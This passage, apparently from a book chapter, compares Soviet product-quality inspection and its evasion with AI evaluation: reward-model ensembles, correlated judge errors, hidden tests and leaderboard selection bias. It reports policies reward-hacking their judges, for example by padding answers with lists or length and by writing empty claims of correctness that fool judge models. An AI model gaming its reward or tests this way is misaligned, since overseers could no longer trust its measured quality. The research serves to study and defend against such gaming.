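Kosygin called for quality certification in 1965, and the government introduced the State Quality Mark in April 1967. It was a five-sided shield containing the letter K, for *kachestvo* ("quality"), turned to look like a pair of scales. A factory could put the Mark on a product once a State Attestation Commission had placed that product in the highest quality category. The criteria were these:

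- its quality matched or exceeded that of the best foreign equivalents
- its quality was stable
- it fully met Soviet state standards and was compatible with international ones
- the factory could produce it economically
- it satisfied the needs of the economy and the population

A commission could check some of this on a test bench. The comparison with foreign goods was looser, because it depended on which foreign refrigerator the commission picked and how much it knew about that model. Planners had never found a good way to measure the needs of the population.

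A Soviet documentary in the Net-Film archive's catalogue shows the Moscow vehicle maker ZIL receiving the Mark. The factory's own commission meets to certify the body shop's work. Later a commission of Gosstandart, the State Committee for Standards, meets and its chairman announces the award. A newsreel in Russian Archives' *Khimmash Quality Mark* (1975) covers a rally for the Mark at a chemical engineering plant in Kurgan. The chairman of the State Attestation Commission, which had judged the plant's products, joined the celebration and spoke alongside the plant's chief engineer, a workshop head and a fitter. We can't tell from this how strict the commission had been.

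The right to use the Mark lasted two or three years. The commission certified a type of product rather than every batch, so a factory could make the goods it submitted more carefully than the ones that followed.

A factory could charge 10 per cent above the normal state price for a certified product, according to TASS's *Russia returns to Soviet-era "Quality Mark" to certify goods* (2014). Like the overpriced new products of the 1930s, certified goods brought in more rubles for the same work. From 1973 the share of goods with the Mark also affected the bonus fund. Kushnirsky reports that the "period of quality" brought no dramatic improvement, which is why planners made the share of certified goods a target in its own right in 1976.

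A factory could raise this share without improving anything. A factory that produces 100 million rubles' worth of goods, including 20 million rubles' worth with the Mark, has a share of 20 per cent. If it stops making 10 million rubles' worth of its ordinary goods, the share rises to 20/90, or 22.2 per cent. The price premium could also raise the share. If instead another product worth 20 million rubles gets the Mark and its price goes up by 10 per cent, certified goods come to 42 million out of 102 million rubles, or 41.2 per cent, compared with 40 per cent at the old prices.

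More seriously, the target gave ministries and factories a common interest in lenient commissions. The commissions' verdicts had been a check on factories, but now they also counted toward a target the factories had to meet. Similarly, when an AI developer starts rewarding a model for its score on a test, the test becomes a weaker check on the model.

### Did the Mark lose its meaning?

In the usual account, the Mark indicated good quality at first, but commissions later awarded it to many goods that disappointed customers. This is plausible given the incentives, but there is little direct evidence of gaming. The account usually comes without figures or documented cases of commissions giving in to pressure. A rising share of certified goods would not prove it either, because the share would also rise if the goods were improving.

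Indirect evidence suggests a gap between what Soviet factories were supposed to make and what they made. *A Comparison of Russian and American Factory Quality Practices* (Pooley and Welsh, 1994) reports a study from the late 1980s in which Hill and McKay compared Soviet and British state standards for machine tools, electric motors, automotive products, refrigerators and cameras, and found no significant differences in the tests or tolerances required. If that is right, the main weakness was in keeping to the standards day after day, which an examination every two or three years was poorly suited to check.

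Pooley and Welsh surveyed 180 production workers at six Russian factories and 228 at American ones. The answers suggested that the Russian factories put more emphasis on schedules and costs and less on quality. Six factories is a small sample, although the answers varied little between them. Pooley and Welsh also cite a study of *Pravda* from 1980 to 1985, which found that poor quality was a recurring subject. The share of top-quality goods was a main indicator in those years, so the target had evidently not solved the problem.

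Lukyanova (2017), in *Product Standardisation in the USSR*, is much more favourable, calling the Soviet system of standards one of the most effective of the twentieth century. She says that quality systems developed at Soviet factories were prototypes for ISO 9000, the international quality management standards. Her evidence for the Soviet system's effectiveness includes the country's role in founding the International Organization for Standardization. Her account is consistent with Hill and McKay's finding that the standards themselves were sound, but it provides little evidence of whether factories followed them. At one Soviet plant in the 1980s, the technical documentation for some products was "literally buried in dust" and nobody had touched it for ten years.

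### Inspectors from outside the factory

That description comes from the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), a study of state acceptance (*gospriemka*), under which outside inspectors worked in the factory every day. A trial began in 1985 at 19 machine-building enterprises, where the new inspectors checked goods that technical control had already approved.

In November 1986 the Politburo discussed preparations for introducing the system more widely. According to *Pravda*'s *Meeting of the Politburo* (1986), the Politburo told regional party committees to make sure the inspectors were well chosen. The committees were not ideal for this job, because they also wanted local factories to meet their plans. Lev Zaikov, the party secretary who oversaw the economy, later said the system had "overt and covert opponents", including ministers and regional officials.

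State acceptance started at some 1,500 enterprises in January 1987. They made up only 3 per cent of Soviet industrial enterprises, but many were very large, and the system covered a fifth of industrial production and 60 per cent of civilian machine-building. If inspectors rejected a product, managers and workers could lose their bonuses.

In January and February industrial output was lower than a year earlier. Severe weather and transport problems contributed, but so did the large number of rejected goods. Growth was 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and 2.4 per cent in the second. The results for the half-year varied a great deal by product:

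| Product | Planned growth in 1987 (%) | Actual growth, January–June (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel pipe | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Cement | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Automobiles | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tractors (by horsepower) | 2.0 | −5.5 |
| Excavators | 1.2 | −6.9 |
| Television sets | 4.1 | −10.0 |
| Turbine generators (by capacity) | 25.5 | −22.0 |

Machinery and household appliances, on which the inspectors concentrated, mostly did badly. State acceptance also covered automobiles heavily, but they kept to the plan. A fall in output was not necessarily a failure. If a tenth of the tractors a factory used to deliver did not work, its output could fall by 10 per cent without farms losing any working tractors.

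Many workers lost pay. The head of one brigade wrote to the minister responsible that average earnings had dropped by 30 per cent and that 20 people had retired in two months. At a Kazakh instrument plant, employees refused to work after none of their truck scales passed inspection. The Soviet press reported at least five work stoppages. Gorbachev said in April that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30 per cent of their wages but were not complaining.

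Workers could not have prevented most of the defects. A party journal attributed 20 per cent of quality problems to workers and 80 per cent to management, which chose the designs, machines and production methods. Withholding a fitter's bonus might make the fitter more careful, but it could not prevent defects caused by a worn-out lathe.

### Why rejections fell by a fifth

In the second quarter of 1987, inspectors rejected 20 per cent fewer products than in the first. Soviet officials treated this as a victory, but the fall could have come from better production or from laxer inspection. Suppose a factory makes 200 faulty pumps in one quarter and inspectors reject 150 of them, then reject 120 the next quarter. The factory may have cut its faulty pumps to 160, with inspectors still catching three quarters of them, or it may still be making 200, with inspectors letting 30 more through.

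Some of the improvement was real. Workers began to consult the standards, and inspectors traced defects to their source and advised on how to prevent them, which *Pravda* described as their main task. Some managers also began tying bonuses to inspection results. At the Liubertsy machine-tool plant near Moscow, the bonus depended on whether goods passed on the first, second or third attempt. In Central Asia, some light-industry workshops lost their whole bonus after a set number of repeated rejections, even if they had met their output targets.

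A few plants made more lasting changes. A Moscow drill factory added a fourth, more advanced process to improve the finish, and a ball-bearing plant in Voronezh introduced more reliable production methods. Managers had avoided such work because stopping the machines put the monthly target at risk. But the CIA notes that the gains were often in a product's appearance rather than other aspects of its quality.

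Other factories found ways around the inspectors:

- One enterprise delayed its quality checks until dark, when defects were harder to see.
- In Latvia, bicycles and mopeds that had failed inspection went back to the workshop, supposedly for repair, and from there straight to the shops. The factory counted them towards its first-quarter output.
- The director of a machine-building plant reused old acceptance stamps on rejected goods.
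- At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then delivered what they made before anyone could check it.
- Three Ukrainian metallurgical combines shipped tens of thousands of tons of substandard products without submitting them for inspection.

Managers could face criminal charges for repeatedly issuing defective products, but according to a Soviet legal official, no law covered avoiding an inspection.

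Some inspectors also passed defective goods. One repeatedly rejected the same faulty industrial scales in a single day, but was worn down and passed them the fourth time the plant sent them back. An audit in Tashkent found that inspectors had ignored obvious faults in textile machinery. The press reported that some inspectors had lost their posts because of "poor moral standards", which the CIA took as a sign that inspectors were accepting bribes from factories. That is a reasonable guess, but it is not a record of any particular bribe.

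A Moscow woman named Kalashnikova saved for three years to buy a colour television. Its legs were different lengths, so it rocked on the table, and the screen went blank after an hour and a half. The registration certificate had the stamp of State Inspection No. 95.

Officials could also relax the rules openly. A Kazakh instrument plant obtained a five-month reprieve, and the television factory in Vitebsk persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they would record. Lithuanian officials agreed with Gosstandart on permitted "deviations" in bicycles and motorcycles. By early June, an instrument plant near Moscow had obtained more than 40 temporary changes to its technical documentation. Such changes meant that a product that would have failed in January could pass in June, within the rules, without being improved.

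Some exemptions were fair, because a factory with old machines or poor materials could not meet the standard. Most suppliers of materials and parts were still outside the system. The CIA considered this probably the most fundamental problem, and found that state acceptance had mostly made it worse.

The CIA's evidence comes largely from cases in the Soviet press, so it cannot show how much of the 20 per cent fall came from better goods. The CIA was unsure whether Moscow had quietly eased its demands or managers had worn the inspectors down. By July, it had seen enough cases to conclude that the two sides had reached a compromise on quality. Many of the compromises began in March, when the factories had to make up for two bad months before the quarter ended.

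### How state acceptance ended

The government next planned to extend the system to another 727 enterprises in January 1988, bringing the total to nearly 2,300. Almost half of the new ones supplied plants that were already under state acceptance, and for the first time the system would cover food processing and construction. Covering suppliers was a sensible response to poor materials, but the expansion needed many more inspectors and threatened to disrupt another group of factories in the same way.

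Economists who wanted market reform disliked the whole approach. One Soviet economic correspondent drew applause at a public lecture for saying that the purchaser was the best control over production and that state acceptance was a retreat from reform. Nikolai Shmelev accepted it as an emergency measure but not as a cure. Georgii Kolmogorov, the head of Gosstandart, agreed that the market should eventually provide most of the control, but he thought inspectors would still be necessary where one producer had a monopoly.

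State acceptance never fully achieved its aims, and the authorities abolished its administration after the Soviet Union broke up. The Quality Mark lasted until 1992. In 2014 Russia announced the return of a quality mark, with salmon as the first product to receive it.

### Inspectors who worked for the buyer

The Soviet armed forces had faced Kolmogorov's problem of a monopoly supplier since the 1930s. If the army received bad rifles, it could not buy from another supplier, so under a 1930 reform it stationed its own inspectors, called military agents, in the arms factories. They could enter any part of the site by day or night and read all the technical documents. If goods were substandard, the agents could refuse them and even halt production.

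These inspectors were much stricter than technical control. In the first nine months of 1940, a munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Technical control scrapped 2.74 per cent of them, and the military agent then scrapped a further 10.5 per cent. At an aircraft factory, the agent found up to 80 defects in planes that technical control had passed. In early 1934 the Tula gun factory presented 3,000 carbines for inspection 23,000 times, an average of almost eight times each. After the war, agents at two armament factories rejected more than 40 per cent of output.

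But their standards slipped when the army urgently needed weapons. Markevich and Harrison give these figures for tanks from one large factory:

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks without defects (%) | 7 | 14 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks the agent tested again (%) | 36 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The army knowingly accepted defective tanks in every year of the war. Across the industry, agents accepted 99 per cent of the tanks supplied in July 1943, often after repeated tests. Much of the improvement at this factory probably came from experience, since the factory had been assembled from plants evacuated from five cities and was still new in 1942.

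Military agents enforced quality better than deadlines. Arms factories regularly reported goods as finished when they would not be ready until the following month. The agents must have known, but they had reported only two of the cases of false reporting that party auditors uncovered. In April 1944 an agent and the director of an armament factory signed a cable claiming 101.5 per cent fulfilment of the plan, although both knew the figure included part of May's output. An agent who gave way on dates could keep the factory's goodwill for arguments about quality.

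Agents were also less strict about ordinary supplies. At some factories, up to half the army footwear they accepted was substandard. One agent might be responsible for six or more establishments and could not check any of them systematically.

Markevich and Harrison warn that their evidence is heavily critical of Soviet weapons because they chose examples to show whether the army got what it had paid for. Those weapons still won the war, and a tank delivered with several faults could be better than no tank.

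They also offer a simple model of why inspection never reached a point where every item passed. The army expects each delivery to be better than the last by an amount γ, and rejects a share β of the goods for every point by which quality falls short of this expectation. Industry would choose a quality of *q*₀ if nobody rejected anything, and raises it by α times the previous rejection rate. If the process settles down, the results are

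rejection rate = βγ

quality = *q*₀ + αβγ.

Suppose the army expects an improvement of 4 points each time and rejects 5 per cent of goods for every missing point, while industry adds 1 point of quality for every 20 per cent of goods rejected. The army will then reject 20 per cent of goods, and quality will be 1 point higher than industry would have chosen. If the army expects 8 points, quality will be 2 points higher, but the army will have to reject 40 per cent of goods. If it expects 20 points, it will reject everything.

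The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the agents' difficulty. The agents could raise quality only by refusing goods, and the army could not go without weapons for long. In 1943 party auditors told the agents to accept most deviations from the standard to avoid delaying supplies to the front.

### Why the army's inspectors did better

The military agents and the state inspectors of 1987 were both formally independent of the factory, but independence also depends on who pays and houses the inspector. Only the defence ministry could pay military agents, and it paid them well. At one factory in 1947 the officers earned up to 2,000 rubles a month and their hired staff 600, while technical control staff averaged 400. The agents still relied on factories for housing, offices and consumer goods, so managers could do them favours. Markevich and Harrison found only one clear case of attempted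 bribery in the archives, from 1936, when a director offered an agent cash to pass substandard armaments. Agents may have been hard to corrupt, but the army may also have covered for them, or the relevant files may still be secret.

An inspector's refusal had more effect in the arms industry because the army was the only customer, and a factory could not sell a rejected bomber to anyone else. The Latvian factory could still send its rejected mopeds to the shops, where people bought scarce goods whatever their condition. State inspectors therefore needed control over deliveries as well as the right to reject goods, and many lacked that control.

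An inspector also has to be able to measure what matters. When state acceptance began, neither factory workers nor inspectors had enough simple testing instruments. A Ukrainian tractor plant had its engineers start making them in March, two months after inspections started, and factories in Rostov asked local research institutes for help. Even with good instruments, the army discovered some defects only after it had accepted the goods, because testing a shell destroys it and a firing range cannot reproduce a battle.

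The hardest condition to meet was that the inspector's superiors accept the lost output. A military agent who rejected weapons was protecting the soldiers who would use them, but the army's supply officers had their own delivery plans. In 1939 party auditors accused the head of air force purchasing of colluding to accept unfinished aircraft. He had called the people who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them.

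Gorbachev tolerated disruption more than most Soviet leaders, and he kept supporting state acceptance after two bad quarters. However, the leadership had expected factories to adjust in two or three months, even though enterprises in the trial had needed four to seven, and it did not lower output targets while the factories adjusted. In March 1987 Zaikov said that in machine-building "growth is not the most important thing". But three months later Gorbachev told the Central Committee that the country still had to meet the goals of the five-year plan.

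## Judging with several reward models at once

A commission, rather than a single inspector, decided whether a Soviet product deserved the Quality Mark. AI developers can similarly use an ensemble, combining the scores of several reward models into one reward. The models all predict the same human judgment, unlike separate rewards for accuracy and brevity. Developers hope the models will make different mistakes, so that a response exploiting a flaw in one gains little from the others.

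The usual way to build an ensemble is to train the same reward model several times. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the order of the training data and the starting values of the part of the model that produces the score. They trained each model on the full set of comparisons because reward models trained on less data performed worse.

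### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the members' scores. A more cautious rule takes the worst score. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ × variance.

The variance is that of the members' scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst | Mean less penalty |
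|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.5 from all five | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 8 from all five | 8 | 8 | 8 |

One member overrates A enough to put it ahead of B on the mean. The other two rules correctly rank B above A, but they also rank B above C, the best response, because one member underrates C. The penalty depends only on the size of the disagreement, regardless of which side is right. All three rules rank D first, although it is the worst response, because every member overrates it.

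The scores also have to be on the same scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one response is than another. If it scored every answer to a prompt 10 points lower, it would predict the same preferences, but its score would be the lowest in the ensemble every time. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues dealt with this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a comparison close to zero.

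### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Since people often disagree about which response is better, the researchers repeated the experiment with a quarter of the training labels reversed.

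In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The worst-score and penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the policy's performance. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members, and a fifth added little.

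Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied where the differences between the reward models in a group should come from. A language model is first pretrained on a huge amount of general text and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning. The Google team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

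The 25 models were almost equally accurate on responses like those in their training data. But two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, so they were less useful as checks on each other.

The largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, were used to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. A still larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ones from the starting model:

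| Used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90 |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, also favoured the ensembles. But it showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than evaluation with the larger reward model had.

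Every member of the ensembles rewarded certain habits, and the policies exaggerated them:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put lists in about half its answers, although only about 8 per cent of the responses in the human preference data contained them.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied much more of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

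People had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and all the reward models extended this preference to lengths far beyond any in the data. The reward models also favored lists, although people had not, so they could share a mistake that did not appear in the human choices.

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The labels may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which favours no particular kind of answer, while human judges can consistently prefer longer answers. Although both experiments used reward models that were tiny by 2026 standards, and developers now often use large general-purpose language models as judges, newer judges still share errors.

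### What five judges are worth

Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.6. We can think of each error as the sum of a common part with variance 0.6 and an individual part with variance 0.4. The individual parts partly cancel when we average *J* models, but the common part stays:

variance of the average error = 0.6 + 0.4/*J*.

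If the errors of *J* reward models each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*). With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the variance for five models is 0.68, and no number of models can bring it below 0.6.

| Number of models | Variance if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
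| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

When their errors have a correlation of 0.6, five models reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four real reward models from three model families were also worth about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes show up as errors shared by the whole ensemble, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

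Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among language models that judged which of two responses was better. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

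Using judges from different companies did not help much, because their leading models were about as correlated with one another as three Gemini models from Google. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90 to 91.5 per cent. Yet GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 per cent, so a weak judge can be a poor addition to the panel even if its mistakes are independent.

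*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. No voting rule could have found the right answer to those 51. Both studies used fixed sets of items, so no policy was searching for answers that the judges would overrate together.

The Soviet commissions may have had a similar weakness, but too little is known about their members to say how independent they were. The two Soviet films about the Quality Mark show the commissions' chairmen but contain little about the other members. If those members also came from organizations that wanted more certified goods, adding people would not have made a commission stricter. Reward models have no stake in the result. They share errors because they share data and pretraining, and a developer who can afford it can vary both.

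### A guarantee for limited search

Afrin and Shihab worked out how much harm the remaining error can do in best-of-*n* sampling, when the ensemble's mean score chooses among *K* responses to a prompt. They divide the ensemble's error into two parts. One is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cannot affect which response wins. The other differs between responses, and their guarantee depends on what it looks like:

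1. Developers have put the members' scores on a common scale, using data that play no part in the search.
2. For each prompt, the part that differs between responses averages zero over the responses the model might generate.
3. Large errors are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance *v*, or rarer.

The errors on different responses need not be independent. Under these assumptions, the ensemble overstates the quality of its chosen response, apart from the part of the error common to all responses, by no more than

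√(2*v* log *K*)

on average, where log is the natural logarithm. The chosen response is worse than the best of the *K* by at most twice this amount, again on average.

In the example with five models and a correlation of 0.6, *v* is 0.68 if the errors are normally distributed. With 32 responses, the limit on overstatement is 2.17 points, compared with 2.63 for a single model and 1.18 for five independent ones. Searching more responses raises the limit only slowly. For the five correlated models, it reaches 3.07 with 1,024 responses.

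These are upper limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average loss in quality never exceeded 12 per cent of its limit.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the reward models chose one. The test was difficult, because only 3 per cent of the answers were correct and 59 per cent of the problems had no correct answer. On the 120 problems kept for testing, choosing by the mean score of all five models gave a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. Choosing by the lowest score, penalising disagreement between the models and using a more elaborate weighting each gave 10.8 per cent, too little improvement over the mean score to be conclusive.

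The scores from several reward models cannot show how much error the models share. If five models all give an answer 8 points, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and all five have overrated it by 3. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good, and a penalty for disagreement cannot catch an error that every model makes.

Some outside measure of quality is needed, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. Another reward model is a risky substitute because it makes mistakes too. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. But when they compared two reward models from different families, the scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on the latter.

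They also derived a version of the guarantee that developers could calculate from test data. With 80 pairs of answers, the limits were as wide as the whole range of possible scores, so the guarantee was useless. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

The guarantee does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps changing in response to the ensemble. The second assumption can then fail, because training moves the policy towards responses that the ensemble overrates. The guarantee also does not cover cases where extremely large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

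### When the policy trains against the ensemble

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing a proxy also improves the true reward if the two are close enough on the starting model's responses. It then uses this result to calculate how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But adding runs of the same training process only brings the average closer to what that process typically produces, so if every run produces a model that overrates long answers, the average will overrate them too.

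Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw something similar with quite different judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The reward rose with the probability that a judge model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. In their first experiment the model judged its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90. When they trained it for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

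The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four judge models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, so a judge that put nearly all its probability on "No" could lower the reward sharply. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found empty arguments that most of the judges accepted. In the version with one judge, giving it the correct answer for just 1 per cent of the problems largely prevented the collapse, which suggests that a few known answers can help more than three extra judges.

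Cautious combination rules can fail in the same way. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a policy with 7 billion parameters overoptimized ensembles of four reward models under both the worst-score and penalty rules. The experiments point to unfamiliar responses as a cause. A reward model agreed with the gold model on 76 per cent of comparisons when the responses resembled its training data, but on only 58 per cent when they contained words that the data gave no reason to expect. These unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on. The paper's method discourages the policy from using such words, and it achieved a higher gold score than either ensemble.

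### Merged and edited reward models

Ensembles also take more compute, because every member has to score every response. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to get the benefits of several models from one. They made eight copies of some of a reward model's internal layers and trained them together on human preferences, so that different copies could specialize. They then averaged the copies' parameters, giving one copy a fixed weight of 75 per cent, to produce a single model of the original size.

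On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the merged reward model scored responses as fast as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long. Fu and Xue trained policies with each and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers. The results for their best version were:

| Rule used by the ensemble | Merged model won (%) | Tied (%) | Ensemble won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
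| Worst score | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Mean less penalty | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

Another version, which used fewer of the copies at a time during training, lost to the mean by 11.8 to 17.1 per cent. Merging therefore has a clearer advantage in computing resources than in quality. Merging also did not stop overoptimization, since gold scores still declined late in training. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the merged model, so it could have missed errors they shared.

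A developer who knows what error the reward models share can try to remove it directly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw. One type of flaw was leaving out necessary caveats from an answer about law or policy. Depending on the model, the sound answer scored higher in only 21 to 77 per cent of these pairs.

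These reward models calculate a score as a weighted sum of internal features. The researchers collected pairs of answers in which the flawed answer had scored higher than the sound one, and measured the average difference between the two answers' features. They then changed the weights so that this difference raised the score less. On the types of flaw they targeted, the share of pairs in which the sound answer scored higher rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods.

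The method needs examples of the flaw, so someone has to find the flaw first. The researchers did not compare the method with an ensemble, nor did they use the edited models to train a policy, which might have exploited a different flaw.

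## Tests the model does not see in training

Rentschler and Roberts gave their judge the correct answers to only a few problems, but for some kinds of work developers can check every answer automatically. A short program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs the model's code and checks the output. Training on such checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*TritonRL*, 2025).

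For code, the reward is often 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains how to produce such tests in bulk. The team collects repairs that programmers made to real software, along with the tests they wrote for those repairs. It restores the software to its faulty state and confirms that the tests fail before the repair and pass after it. The model then receives a description of the fault and earns the reward if its own repair passes the tests.

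A half-written program earns no reward, just as half-built machines stopped counting toward a Soviet factory's results after the 1965 switch to sales revenue. Both rules give credit only when an outside purchaser or test accepts the work. Soviet purchasers could rarely refuse bad goods, whereas a developer can reject a failing program during training and lose almost nothing. However, a purchaser could notice unexpected faults, while a test detects only those its author anticipated.

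Suppose a program gives the wrong output for 5 per cent of possible inputs. If the tests use ten inputs chosen at random, the program has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing them all. With 100 inputs, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. But if the program fails only in a rare case that the test author forgot, a thousand ordinary tests will miss the fault, and training will make the model more likely to write such programs.

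### Three uses of a hidden test

A hidden test is one the model cannot read while it works. Developers can use it to calculate the reward, to choose between versions of a model, or to run a final check that affects neither the reward nor the choice.

Hiding the tests stops a model from copying the expected answers out of the test file. But if the model is rewarded for passing them, training reinforces whatever behavior passes, so over many thousands of attempts the model can adapt to the tests' peculiarities without ever reading them.

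In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code along with a proof that it was correct. A proof checker listed the conditions that had to hold, and the reward was the weighted share of them that the model had proved, including hidden ones taken from a reference proof. The researchers evaluated the model separately on software faults kept out of training, grading its repairs with each project's own withheld tests. The share it repaired rose from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent.

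*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) kept its hidden test for a final check. Coding agents (AI models that write and run programs on their own) tried to improve a program that analyses recordings of Quran recitation. In the first study, the agents could optimize against all the examples, so a rising score could mean either a better method or more memorizing. In the second, the agents worked with 151 examples, and the experimenters held back another 107 to score each final program after the run ended.

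If a developer sees a poor result on a final test, changes the model and runs the test again, it is no longer just a final check, because it now influences which version is kept. This influence is much weaker than that of a reward. Choosing one of 20 versions can pass on at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the test, while each pass-or-fail reward can pass on up to one bit, and training may use millions of them.

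### The best of twenty

Even this weaker influence makes a test score misleading. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, with a true score of 70. Their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what a 500-question test would produce. If the developer picks the version with the highest measured score, that score will be 73.7 on average.

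The amount by which the best score overstates the true one is, on average,

σ × *m*(*N*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and *m*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws *m* is 1.87, so the overstatement is 3.7 points.

| Versions compared | Average overstatement (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
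| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Nobody has cheated, and the test was accurate for each version on its own. A fresh test of the chosen version would give 70 on average. In practice, all the versions usually take the same questions, so their errors are correlated, and only the part of the error that differs between versions can inflate the chosen version's score. With a correlation of 0.6, the overstatement from choosing among 20 versions falls to about 2.4 points.

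Choosing by a noisy test is still worthwhile when the versions differ in quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are again independent, the winner of 20 will on average score 5.3 points above the mean, and half of that lead will be real. The developer has found a better model but should not publish the winning score as a measure of its quality.

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other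 models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a company that could choose which score to publish could have picked the higher one.

Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Their mathematical point holds regardless, because the best of several noisy scores is always biased upwards.

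### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

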